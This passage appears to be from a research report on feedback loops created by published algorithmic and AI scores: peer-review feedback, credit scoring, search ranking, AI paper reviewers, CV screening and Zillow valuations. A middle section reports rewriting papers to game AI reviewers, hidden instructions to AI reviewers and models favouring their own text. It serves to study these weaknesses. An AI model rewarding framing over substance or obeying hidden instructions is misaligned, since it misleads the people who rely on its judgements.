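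Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews in the trial. Of these, 18,946 received comments, and most of the others were good enough not to need any. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Even if nobody had revised the selected reviews that got no comments, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

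To check whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from cases where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the result doesn't apply to every revision. Reviewers who revised after getting comments made their reviews 80 words longer on average. Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who judge peer reviews are biased by length, which could explain some of the preference.

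Three revisions that they reproduce are of very different value:

- One reviewer had called an assumption "strong" without saying why. After the AI's comment, the reviewer cited two earlier works that went beyond the assumption and asked how the new method would behave without it. This gives the paper's authors much more to work with.
- Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered only one kind of visual task. The AI offered two questions as examples of what to ask, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.
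- A third reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already had a result for one Llama model. The reviewer then asked for results on a newer one, which may be a fair request or may just keep an answered objection alive.

The pasted questions are the closest thing here to gaming, because they make the review more specific without the reviewer thinking any further about the paper. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received AI feedback in a live review process. They found both opportunities and tensions, and recommend designing such tools to protect the reviewer's own expertise and responsibility.

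The comments lengthened the discussion but had little effect on the reviewers' verdicts. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the AI had been assigned to comment on the review, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Average scores changed no more than in the control group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be chance. If a funder sent similar comments to applicants, their proposals would probably be clearer and longer. The trial is not evidence that their projects would be better, because the reviewers were only revising text and could not do anything comparable to running a pilot experiment.

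### People paid according to a known rule

People have a stronger reason to adapt when they are paid to, and they can adapt more easily when they know the exact scoring rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested both with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app then offered weekly challenges. In the main one, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. The scoring rules came from machine learning, but each was a weighted sum of at most three features, which is far easier to understand than a language model.

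The experiment first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks the app paid participants for one habit, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, which supports Frankel and Kartik's assumption that this ability varies.

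Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to build a rule that resists manipulation, and compared it with an ordinary one. For income, the ordinary rule added 0.625 US cents to the payment for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text and added 0.065 cents for each incoming text. The resistant rule still added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call, but subtracted only 0.107 cents for each outgoing text. It also ignored incoming texts and subtracted 0.121 cents for each evening text. Frankel and Kartik recommend, on theoretical grounds, deliberately under-reacting in this way to features that are easy to change.

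Each participant was assigned one of the two rules and either saw the exact rule, along with a payment calculator, or learned only what the app was meant to predict. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment, averaged over challenges about income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Rule hidden | Rule known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Resistant rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

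Revealing the ordinary rule to participants raised its error by 23%, and revealing the manipulation-resistant rule raised its error by 13%. When participants knew the rule, the resistant rule's error was 13% lower than the ordinary rule's. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that openness raises error by about 8%, based on comparing the revealed resistant rule with the hidden ordinary rule. In weeks when participants had no reason to game the rules, the resistant rule's error was slightly higher than the ordinary rule's ($3.75 compared with $3.70).

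All the changes in behaviour here count as gaming, since making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. People who knew only the goal tended to game in the wrong direction. In the income challenge they made about 7 fewer calls a week than usual and sent 14 more texts, although the ordinary rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. These averages are noisy and none clearly differs from zero, but the pattern fits the hiring studies, in which applicants also had to guess. Rotterdam School of Management advises employers to disclose the criteria that their AI uses. Disclosure would correct false beliefs about AI, but the Kenyan results suggest it would also make scores less accurate if applicants can easily change what the AI measures.

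Another weakness of the experiment, which isn't visible in the percentages, is that phone use predicted income very poorly. It explained only about 2% of the differences between people, and it predicted intelligence even less well. Only the phone-activity score, which was itself calculated from phone data, was easy to predict. For income and intelligence, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the ordinary rule before any gaming, and nobody could have gamed it. For income, a flat payment would probably have been more accurate than either rule once participants knew how it worked, since knowing the rule raised the ordinary rule's error by 19%. The resistant rule limited the damage from gaming, but its income predictions had hardly any accuracy to lose.

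The samples were also small for comparing errors, with 216 to 252 weekly results for each combination of rule and openness. These figures come from the April 2020 version of the paper. Björkegren and colleagues have since revised it, and by August 2026 they called it *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

A funder could ask people who write proposals how applicants would manipulate each part of one, since it couldn't easily pay applicants to reveal this. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change their phone habits for a given payment. They used the predictions to estimate how hard each habit was to change, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with those from the experiment, although the forecasters generally thought the habits were easier to change than they were.

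### A music market with several histories

A score can affect an outcome through the audience's reaction as well as the applicant's. To isolate the audience's reaction, researchers need something whose quality stays fixed while its score varies. Songs work well because a recording stays the same however many people download it.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing what anyone else had done. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so each song's popularity developed independently in each world. The download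 counts came from people's choices and involved no AI.

When people could see the download counts, the hits were bigger and it was harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects grew when the site made social influence stronger by listing the songs in order of popularity. Quality alone did not decide success, because the same song could do much better in one world than in another. Watts later gave the example of a song that came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

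Quality still affected a song's success. The choices of participants who saw no download counts gave an independent measure of each song's appeal. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A funder would need a similarly independent measure of proposals to check its scores. If funding worked in the same way, a published score would matter most for the many proposals of middling quality, which reviewers already find hard to choose between.

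*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested what happens when published popularity figures are false. The experiment, which had 12,207 participants, let songs build up real download counts and then inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is almost exactly the test that Biggs proposed for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it changed people's beliefs about the songs without changing the songs themselves.

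The false ranking did not hold across the whole market, however, as the very best songs recovered in the long run after starting at the bottom. Inverting the ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A funder's misleading scores might likewise lead backers to fund fewer projects, as well as the wrong ones.

A good research project would probably have a harder time recovering from a bad score than a good song. Visitors could judge a song for themselves in a few minutes, while a backer may wait years to find out whether a project was good. A song with few downloads also stayed on the site for the next visitor to try, but a project that gets no money may never start. On the other hand, the songs' download counts came from strangers with unknown tastes, and professional backers may rely less on a score than teenagers choosing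 free music.

### One random vote

Download counts contain some real information, so following them is partly sensible. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) used random votes, which contain none. Their experiment, which also involved no AI, ran for five months on a social news website where users vote each other's comments up or down. The researchers randomly assigned each of 101,281 new comments to receive one positive vote, one negative vote or no added vote.

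A fake upvote made the next person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it. This effect accumulated as more people voted, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote also led some people to downvote the comment, but others responded by upvoting it, which cancelled out the effect. Fake upvotes raised ratings in discussions of politics and business, for example, but not in those about economics or information technology.

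The simple cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues does not predict this asymmetry, because in it a false "bad" verdict misleads people as easily as a false "good" one. The news site's users generally voted up more often than down, and some seem to have voted up comments because they thought those comments had been treated unfairly. People are less likely to correct a low score for a research proposal in this way. Voting is free and takes a second, while a backer who disagrees with a score of 3 has to put money into the proposal. Backers may also never read a proposal with a low score, whereas the users who corrected scores on the news site could see the comment.

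### Search results in a different order

Search engines are the closest parallel to the funder's published AI scores, because an algorithm ranks the pages and every user sees the order. The most direct experiment grew out of the European Commission's case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) set out to measure how much the order of results affects what people click on. The size of this effect gives a lower limit on a search engine's performative power.

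The researchers wrote a browser extension that could rearrange search pages before the user saw them. For each search, it picked an arrangement at random, such as the original page or one with the first two results swapped. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Users in an early test also gave no sign of noticing the rearrangements. Over five months, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks during their ordinary searches, almost all of them on Google.

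Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its normal position. Its share fell to 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and to about 16% when the extension moved it down two. The page and the search were the same in each case, so the drop came from position alone. Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches with shopping boxes, moving the first result down one place and putting advertisements and boxes above the results together reduced its clicks by 66%.

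In every order that the extension tried, the top result got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all of these rankings were close to performatively stable. Suppose a search engine used clicks to measure relevance and put the most-clicked result first. Whether it started with the normal order or with the first two results swapped, the clicks would support that order and the engine would keep it. This is evidence that a widely used search engine can have several stable states.

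Clicks still contain information about relevance, but a search engine has to compare different results in the same position to find it. When the extension put other results at the top, they got fewer clicks there than Google's usual first result did, so by this test Google's order reflected relevance better than the alternatives. A funder could similarly vary at random which of two closely matched proposals it lists first, then check which one attracts more interest in the same position.

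The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the participants' habits may not be typical. But the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places, so the finding is less likely to be peculiar to this group. The extension also swapped only results that Google had already placed in its top three. With a poor page at the top, users might have looked further down or lost trust in the ranking. The Commission had to stop its own experiment on Microsoft's Bing after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse. Clicking on a web page also takes far less commitment than awarding a grant, and a backer about to spend a million pounds will presumably read past the first entry on a list.

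### Beyond the first round

Most of these experiments cover a single round, so they can show how people respond but not where a feedback loop ends. In the hiring studies, no employer used the distorted answers to train its next evaluator. The ICLR system commented only once on each review. The researchers in the Kenyan study didn't refit their rules after participants had gamed them, and no one retrained Google's algorithm on the rearranged pages. In the music market and on the news site, reactions could build on earlier reactions, but both sites only added up downloads or votes and had no evaluator to retrain.

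Björkegren and colleagues simulated what retraining might do to a rule that relies mainly on one feature that is easy to change. The rule's average squared error is 0.27 before anyone reacts, but rises to nearly 4,000 once people respond to it. Refitting the rule to only the latest round of data makes it alternate between giving that feature a high weight and a low one, without ever settling. Refitting it to all the data so far gives an error of 626 after the first refit, 8.4 after the second and 2.1 after the hundredth. The rule that allows for manipulation from the start has an error of 1.94.

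Björkegren and colleagues picked these numbers to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, and real applicants would rarely react so strongly. Still, the simulation is consistent with Farina and Perdomo's result that fitting an evaluator to all past rounds can work when fitting it only to the latest round fails. It also shows that most of the damage can come in the first two rounds, before the evaluator has had much chance to learn how people respond.

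## Tests of AI evaluators with optimised submissions

In the Kenyan experiment, people had to change how they used their phones for a week to raise their scores. An author can have a language model rewrite a paper in a few minutes, and researchers can test how much this raises the score without recruiting applicants. They have an AI evaluator score a submission, change its presentation but not its substance, and have the evaluator score it again. If the score rises, either the new presentation or chance caused the increase.

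Some changes in presentation deserve a higher score, because a clearer paper is more useful. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a rewrite as gaming if it raises the AI's score but expert reviewers would rate the two versions about equally. AI scores also vary from one run to the next, so a fair test has to allow for how often an unedited paper would score higher on a second run.

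Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, and most conferences reject papers for this. The rewrites in the following tests contain no hidden instructions, and conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their writing.

### Papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a language model 60 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, each with an AI review, and had it rewrite each paper once without human oversight. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average AI review score rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so an author who submitted the result unread would risk misconduct.

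Three other studies from 2026 repeated the rewriting over several rounds. Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstract, which makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Their sample had 40 rejected papers by humans, 40 rejected papers by AI, and 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each of three styles of rewriting, a program tried 20 or more versions of the abstract and kept the one that an AI reviewer (GPT 5.4 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash) scored highest. Optimising an abstract took about five minutes and cost $1.

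A rewrite counted as a success if the average score from eight reviews rose and a statistical test indicated that the rise was unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of the three styles succeeded for about 38% of the rejected papers. Among the successes, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI had clearly rejected at first, and below 30% for borderline papers. Many successful rewrites still didn't turn a rejection into an acceptance.

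Chance probably produced some of the 38%. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unaffected papers and each paper gets three independent tries, about 14% will pass at least once, so most of the 38% must have another cause. The evidence from the journal papers is weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues used only the most effective style on them, and it succeeded for four of the 20 papers with Gemini and one of the 20 with GPT. Chance alone would produce the GPT result. These papers were about twice as long, so their abstracts made up a smaller part of what the AI read.

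The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although the methods and results had not changed. The new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals by a statistical measure. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have judged the science differently because of how the abstract described it.

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, let a program edit everything in a paper except its data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results. They used more than 500 recent unpublished papers that the reviewing models were unlikely to have seen in training, mostly on machine learning. In up to eight rounds, the program read the AI reviews, revised the paper, and kept a revision only if the reviews became more favourable. The average score rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The average rose from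 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini.

Changing how a paper described its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences. In one case, an AI reviewer criticised a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. After a revision described the same two datasets as complementary, the review praised the experiments as comprehensive, and the score rose from 3 to 6. The review still listed the small number of datasets as a weakness, but in milder terms. But the program's revisions did not reliably soften the criticism, which became harsher in 31.6% of rounds. For papers with real gaps in their experiments, scores mostly stopped rising at 5 to 5.5.

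Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found a much smaller effect. They had one openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B, both review and edit 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language technology conferences. After ten rounds of reviews and cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers scored higher than at the start and 22% scored lower. But when the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% scored lower. The edits therefore raised the share of papers with a higher score by only about 9 percentage points.

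Hatzel and colleagues also tried an editor that was allowed to fabricate evidence. It did no better, with 36% of papers scoring higher and 28% lower. They suggest that the new material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much.

| Study | Papers | What could change | AI reviewers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 | Whole text, rewritten once | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average gain of 0.45 points |
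| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 80 in the main test | Abstract only | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | Clear gain for about 38% |
| Yang and colleagues | More than 500 | Everything except the evidence | Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Average gain of 1.21 points |
| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 | Cosmetic edits throughout | Qwen3.6-35B | 36% scored higher, compared with 27% without edits |

Selection is one likely reason the results differ. The programs in the abstract study and in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* discarded versions that didn't improve the reviews, while the editor in *Review Arcade* kept revising the latest version whether or not it had improved them. A determined author would also discard bad versions, so the larger effects are probably the better guide to what such an author could achieve.

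Selection is only part of the explanation. On a smaller set of papers, Yang and colleagues also ran an ordinary revising program without that filter or any instruction to game the reviewer. It still raised scores by 0.90 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.55 with Sonnet 4.5, more than half the full system's gain on the same papers. The studies also used different reviewing models, papers and rating scales.

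### Whether the substance stayed the same

Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. By the study's threshold, the scientific content was the same in only 20 pairs. The raters found almost no difference in the experimental set-up, but they gave the main conclusions 0.97 out of 2 for similarity, where 1 means partly different. Yang and colleagues still conclude that the revisions changed the framing but not the science.

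That reading is generous, because a paper's main claims are part of what a reviewer should judge. If a revision makes a stronger claim from the same experiment, the claim is less well supported than before, and the score should arguably fall. An AI reviewer that raises the score instead is making a worse mistake than rewarding good style. None of the four studies had human reviewers score both versions, so they don't show how much of the gain experts would have endorsed.

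Some of the gain may be deserved, because AI comments can lead to real improvements. In *LLM-REVAL*, a simulation of research and peer review, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) revised papers in response to AI reviews and then examined the complaints missing from the next reviews. They excluded those that only new work could have answered, such as requests for another baseline. Of the remaining 174, the revisions had addressed 81, or 47%. The other 93 disappeared without being addressed, perhaps because the new wording no longer triggered the complaint or because the AI reviewer doesn't raise the same points every time.

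### Defences for paper review

None of the studies of rewritten papers tested a defence. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test an AI reviewer on such rewrites before using it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the AI score the methods, experiments and results first, and judge the writing separately. This may help, but a paper's account of its experiments would still influence the first score.

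Keeping the choice of model secret gives partial protection, because an author can still practise on a different AI reviewer. In tests by Yang and colleagues, papers gained an average of 1.42 points when reviewed by the model they had been optimised for, and 0.88 points, a little over a third less, when reviewed by a different model. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that rewrites often worked on models and review instructions they had not been optimised for, though less often than on the original ones.

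Baumann and colleagues point out that a trick that impresses one human reviewer may not impress the next, and that a panel's errors partly cancel. Several AI reviewers, however, may all respond to the same rewrite, which is a version of the monoculture problem that Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled for hiring.

### Papers and CVs written by AI

For the main experiment in *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had AI write a paper from the keywords of each. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro then reviewed all 200 papers. The AI-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale. With an acceptance threshold of 6, GPT-5.5 accepted 56% of the AI-written papers and 47% of the human-written ones. Gemini accepted 71% and 47%.

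Nobody had run the experiments in the AI-written papers. The writing program predicted what the results might be, and Li, Gu and colleagues capped the reported improvements at those in the matching human paper. The AI reviewers had only the text to judge by, and they gave higher scores to well-told accounts of work that nobody had done. This is a different problem from a change in presentation, because the substance was missing.

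Li, Gu and colleagues selected the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favoured the AI-written paper most strongly, and two people with graduate training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who had written what. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgements and the AI-written one in 10, and called the other 3 ties. The difference could easily be chance, but even an equal split would have been a clear disagreement with the AI reviewers, which had favoured the AI-written paper in every pair. Because the researchers chose the most extreme pairs, the result doesn't show what people would think of a typical one.

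In another part of the study, which came closer to keeping the substance fixed, a language model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing their results. The average AI score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

The AI reviewers' scores also depended on a paper's subject. Among papers that human reviewers had rated equally highly, those about the failures or risks of AI scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than those proposing new methods. Li, Gu and colleagues suspect that training models to be positive makes them mark down papers about harm. If authors discovered such a preference, some would presumably choose other topics, so the evaluator would change what research people do as well as how they present it.

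AI evaluators of CVs show a stronger preference for AI-written text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the CV, then chose between their own summary and the human one. After adjustment for measurable features of the text, such as length and complexity, the major models chose their own summary about 84 to 91 times out of 100, a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points over the human one.

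Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. The effect would probably be smaller in real hiring, because the models in the experiment compared only the summaries, while employers ordinarily consider differences in experience and education too. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the measured features may miss part of what makes one summary better than another.

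DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. An applicant may therefore get most of the benefit from any good model, without knowing which one the employer uses. Applicants who write their own CVs would be at the greatest disadvantage.

Unlike the studies of paper review, Xu and colleagues' study tested two defences. One told the model to ignore where a CV had come from and consider only its content. The other combined the model's vote with the votes of smaller models that are less able to recognise their own text. Xu and colleagues report that these defences reduced the preference for a model's own text over human text by 17% to 63%. Nobody had optimised the summaries used in the tests to defeat the defences.

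### Web pages written for AI answers

Website owners have a similar incentive, because an AI system that answers questions from the web cites only some of the pages it reads. Rewriting pages to earn more of these citations is called generative engine optimisation. In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues showed that editing a page's content could make it more visible in AI answers. Vishwakarma and colleagues later gave six models two competing sources at a time. The sources' relevance and position mostly determined which one an answer cited first, and formatting made little difference.

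*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested formatting and position in more realistic searches. An agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web. From the saved searches, Selvam and Ghosh picked 113 pairs of pages that appeared in the same search results and supported the same fact. A human check later confirmed that 103 of the pairs qualified. They then changed one page's layout or swapped the two pages' positions, and had the model write its final answer again with the rest of the conversation unchanged.

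One version of the page presented its facts in continuous prose, and the other used headings, short paragraphs and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.7. The total number of citations in the answer didn't rise. The structured version was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to be cited at all, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 10.4, so this difference may be due to chance. The structured layout seems to have brought more citations to pages that the answer would mostly have cited anyway.

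The effect of position was much smaller than it first appeared. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages listed first in the search results and 42.8% of those listed fifth. But search engines put more relevant pages first, so most of this gap could be due to relevance. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages, the higher position added only 7.9 percentage points. In 56 pairs held back for confirmation, it added nothing, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

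People in the browser experiment on Google responded much more strongly to position than the AI agent did. The agent received the text of all five results at once, whereas people usually click before reading any of the pages. If this explains the difference, rankings may be less self-fulfilling when the audience is AI agents that read everything on the list. An agent that reads only the first few entries might behave more like a person.

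The audit can't show whether rewriting a page would help it appear in search results, because the searches were already complete. The answers were also noisy: about 15% of the model's decisions on whether to cite a page changed when it answered again from exactly the same material.

AI agents that shop for customers also choose between competing pages, but a shopper usually buys one product, while a typical answer in the audit cited six sources. A seller therefore needs the agent to choose its product and gains little from a few extra mentions. The nearest equivalent in *CITECHOICE* is whether an answer cites a page at all, and the effect of layout on that outcome was uncertain.

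### When many applicants rewrite

In the pass-mark model, any mark is useless if gaming it takes almost no effort. Rewriting a paper takes almost no effort, but it can add only a limited number of points. The ceiling of 5 to 5.5 for papers with weak experiments is below the usual acceptance threshold of 6, so a cut-off at 6 would still exclude many of them. More computing power might raise that ceiling. In one case where the normal search had failed, Li, Zhang and colleagues used about 17 times as much computing power and gained roughly another point. A single paper is little evidence, but if the result is typical, authors with more computing power have an advantage.

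The benefit also depends on how many reviewers use AI. Baumann and colleagues used labels from the detection company Pangram, which classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as written by AI. If a rewrite raised the scores in those reviews by 1.21 points and left the others unchanged, a paper's average score would rise by about 0.25 points. If AI wrote all the reviews, the average would rise by 1.21 points. Authors therefore have more reason to rewrite their papers as AI does more of the reviewing.

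These tests can't show how many authors already optimise their papers for AI reviewers. An optimised paper looks much like a carefully edited one, and the author may not see any difference either. Someone who revises a paper until a chatbot's criticism becomes milder is following roughly the same procedure as the programs in these studies, possibly without meaning to game anyone.

The effect on selection depends on how unequal the gains are, as with the job applicants who adapted to an AI assessor. In the study of abstracts, successful rewrites added at least 1.25 points to papers that the AI had clearly rejected, and about 0.75 to borderline ones. Widespread rewriting would therefore narrow the spread of scores and make the papers harder to tell apart. Part of the difference in gains may be luck, because papers that score badly by chance tend to score higher on a second reading.

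Rewriting also makes the papers more alike. In Baumann and colleagues' study, one round of rewriting raised the average similarity of abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529, on a scale where 1 means identical. An evaluator retrained on such papers might rely less on style, because style would no longer distinguish them. Authors would then look for whatever the new version rewards. None of these studies retrained an evaluator on rewritten submissions and let the authors respond, so nobody knows whether repeated rounds of retraining and rewriting would stabilise, or how well the final scores would reflect quality.

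## Studies of markets that live with published scores

To see where a feedback loop ends, researchers need a score that has been public for years and whose publisher keeps recalculating it from the outcomes it influences. The best-studied example is the Zestimate, the house valuation published by the American property website Zillow.

### House valuations that help to set prices

Zillow publishes machine-learning valuations of about 104 million American homes, whether or not they are for sale. When a home comes on the market, its page shows the valuation just below the asking price. Much like an estate agent, the algorithm averages the prices of similar homes recently listed or sold, sometimes hundreds of them. If its valuations influence those prices, they also influence its later valuations.

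In *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) measured each link of this loop. They saved the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They needed these copies because Zillow sometimes recalculates its charts of past valuations with its newest algorithm, so the charts can differ from what sellers and buyers saw at the time.

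High valuations and high asking prices usually go together because both reflect the quality of the house. To isolate the effect of the valuation, Fu and colleagues used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. As a hypothetical example, suppose one change gave more weight to a second bathroom. Valuations of two-bathroom houses would jump, even though neither the houses nor buyers' tastes had changed. If owners who listed such houses just after the change asked for more than those who listed just before it, the valuation was probably the reason. This comparison is valid only if people didn't change their own views about bathrooms at the same time.

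A 1% higher Zillow valuation before listing raised a house's asking price by 0.733% on average. After listing, for a given asking price, a 1% higher valuation raised the sale price by 0.081%. Adding $10,000 to the valuation of a $500,000 house would therefore raise the asking price by about $7,300 if Zillow did it before listing, or the sale price by about $800 if it did it afterward.

The first estimate comes from 17,364 homes and stays large in every version of the analysis, though it falls to 0.579 when the sample is limited to homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change. The second is much less robust. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas doesn't require public disclosure of sale prices. Without the June change, it drops to 0.054 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It rises to 0.181 if the sample includes valuations recorded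 up to five days after listing instead of three. In the main analysis, Fu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether a house sold or how quickly.

### How an error fades

Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar houses, each worth 100, whose owners would normally ask for 102. They made Zillow's valuations 20% too high on average and let the loop run. The table shows one round of their equations, simplified so that every house sells immediately and Zillow weights asking and sale prices equally.

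| | Without the error | With the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation before listing | 100 | 120 |
| Asking price | 102 | 116.7 |
| Valuation after listing | 100 | 128.3 |
| Sale price | 100 | 102.3 |
| Next valuation of similar houses | 100 | 108.3 |

The error of 20 shrinks to 8.3 after one round, 3.5 after two and 1.4 after three. In the full simulation, prices take about 60 weeks to return to normal, probably because houses already on the market keep their inflated valuations until they sell.

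The error fades because a full round trip multiplies it by about 0.42, a feedback strength well below 1, the limit for retraining to converge. Fu and colleagues explain the fading mainly by the fact that each effect in the chain is smaller than one, but this is incomplete because the error grows at one step. When an owner asks for 116.7, Zillow treats the high price as evidence that the house is worth more and raises its valuation from 120 to 128.3. Averaging also reduces errors. If Zillow overvalues one house and undervalues its neighbour, the errors largely cancel in the next valuation, so only errors shared by a whole local market spread far.

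In the simulation, the asking price affects the sale price only through Zillow's valuation. Errors could last longer if the asking price also affects the sale price directly. In the data, each extra 1% on the asking price went with an extra 0.94% on the sale price. Much of that link must come from the quality of the houses, which owners know better than Zillow does. If the link were entirely causal, each round would multiply an error by about 0.75. An initial error of 20 would still fade, but to 8.6 after three rounds instead of 1.4.

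The start of the pandemic provided a test with real prices. When the US government declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, some houses were already on the market at asking prices their owners had set earlier. In some postcodes these houses then sold for more, relative to their asking prices, than expected from past sales and the area's features, and in others they sold for less. Fu and colleagues treated these unexplained differences as local accidents and followed the houses listed afterwards. If the loop amplified accidents, the gap between lucky and unlucky areas should have kept growing.

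The price gaps didn't widen. For houses listed in May and June, asking prices were about 4% higher in the lucky areas and sale prices about 5% higher. For those listed in September and October, the gaps were about 3% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The result for valuations is less clear, because their gap was still 4% for houses listed in November and December, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Prices might also have moved apart and back again without Zillow, since estate agents look at recent sales too. The test is good evidence against a runaway loop in these cities, but weak evidence that the loop transmitted the shock at all.

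### When people trust the valuation more

The simulation keeps people's reliance on Zillow fixed. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, let it change, and their model produces a much worse outcome. They agree that a mistake about a single house fades and that the loop does not create price bubbles, but they worry that the algorithm can become overconfident.

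Zillow publishes a range around each valuation, and a narrow range tells people that the valuation is reliable. To calculate the range, it needs to know how large its errors are. It can't observe what a house is really worth, so in the model it compares its valuations with sale prices, which the valuations have already influenced. If buyers and sellers give the valuation a weight between 0 and 1 and their own judgement the rest, then, leaving aside random noise,

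measured error = (1 − weight) × true error.

Suppose Zillow values a house $20,000 too high. If people give the valuation a weight of 0.15, the house sells for $3,000 more than it otherwise would, and Zillow records an error of $17,000. The recorded error is $10,000 at a weight of 0.5 and zero at a weight of 1. As the recorded error falls, Zillow publishes a narrower range, people give the valuation more weight, and the recorded error falls again.

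Malik and Manzoor prove that complete reliance is always an equilibrium of this process, and that it is the only one if the algorithm's errors are small enough compared with people's own. Under complete reliance, sale prices match the valuations perfectly and no longer depend on what buyers would have wanted without them. If the algorithm's errors are large enough compared with people's own, complete reliance leaves sellers worse off than they would be with no algorithm.

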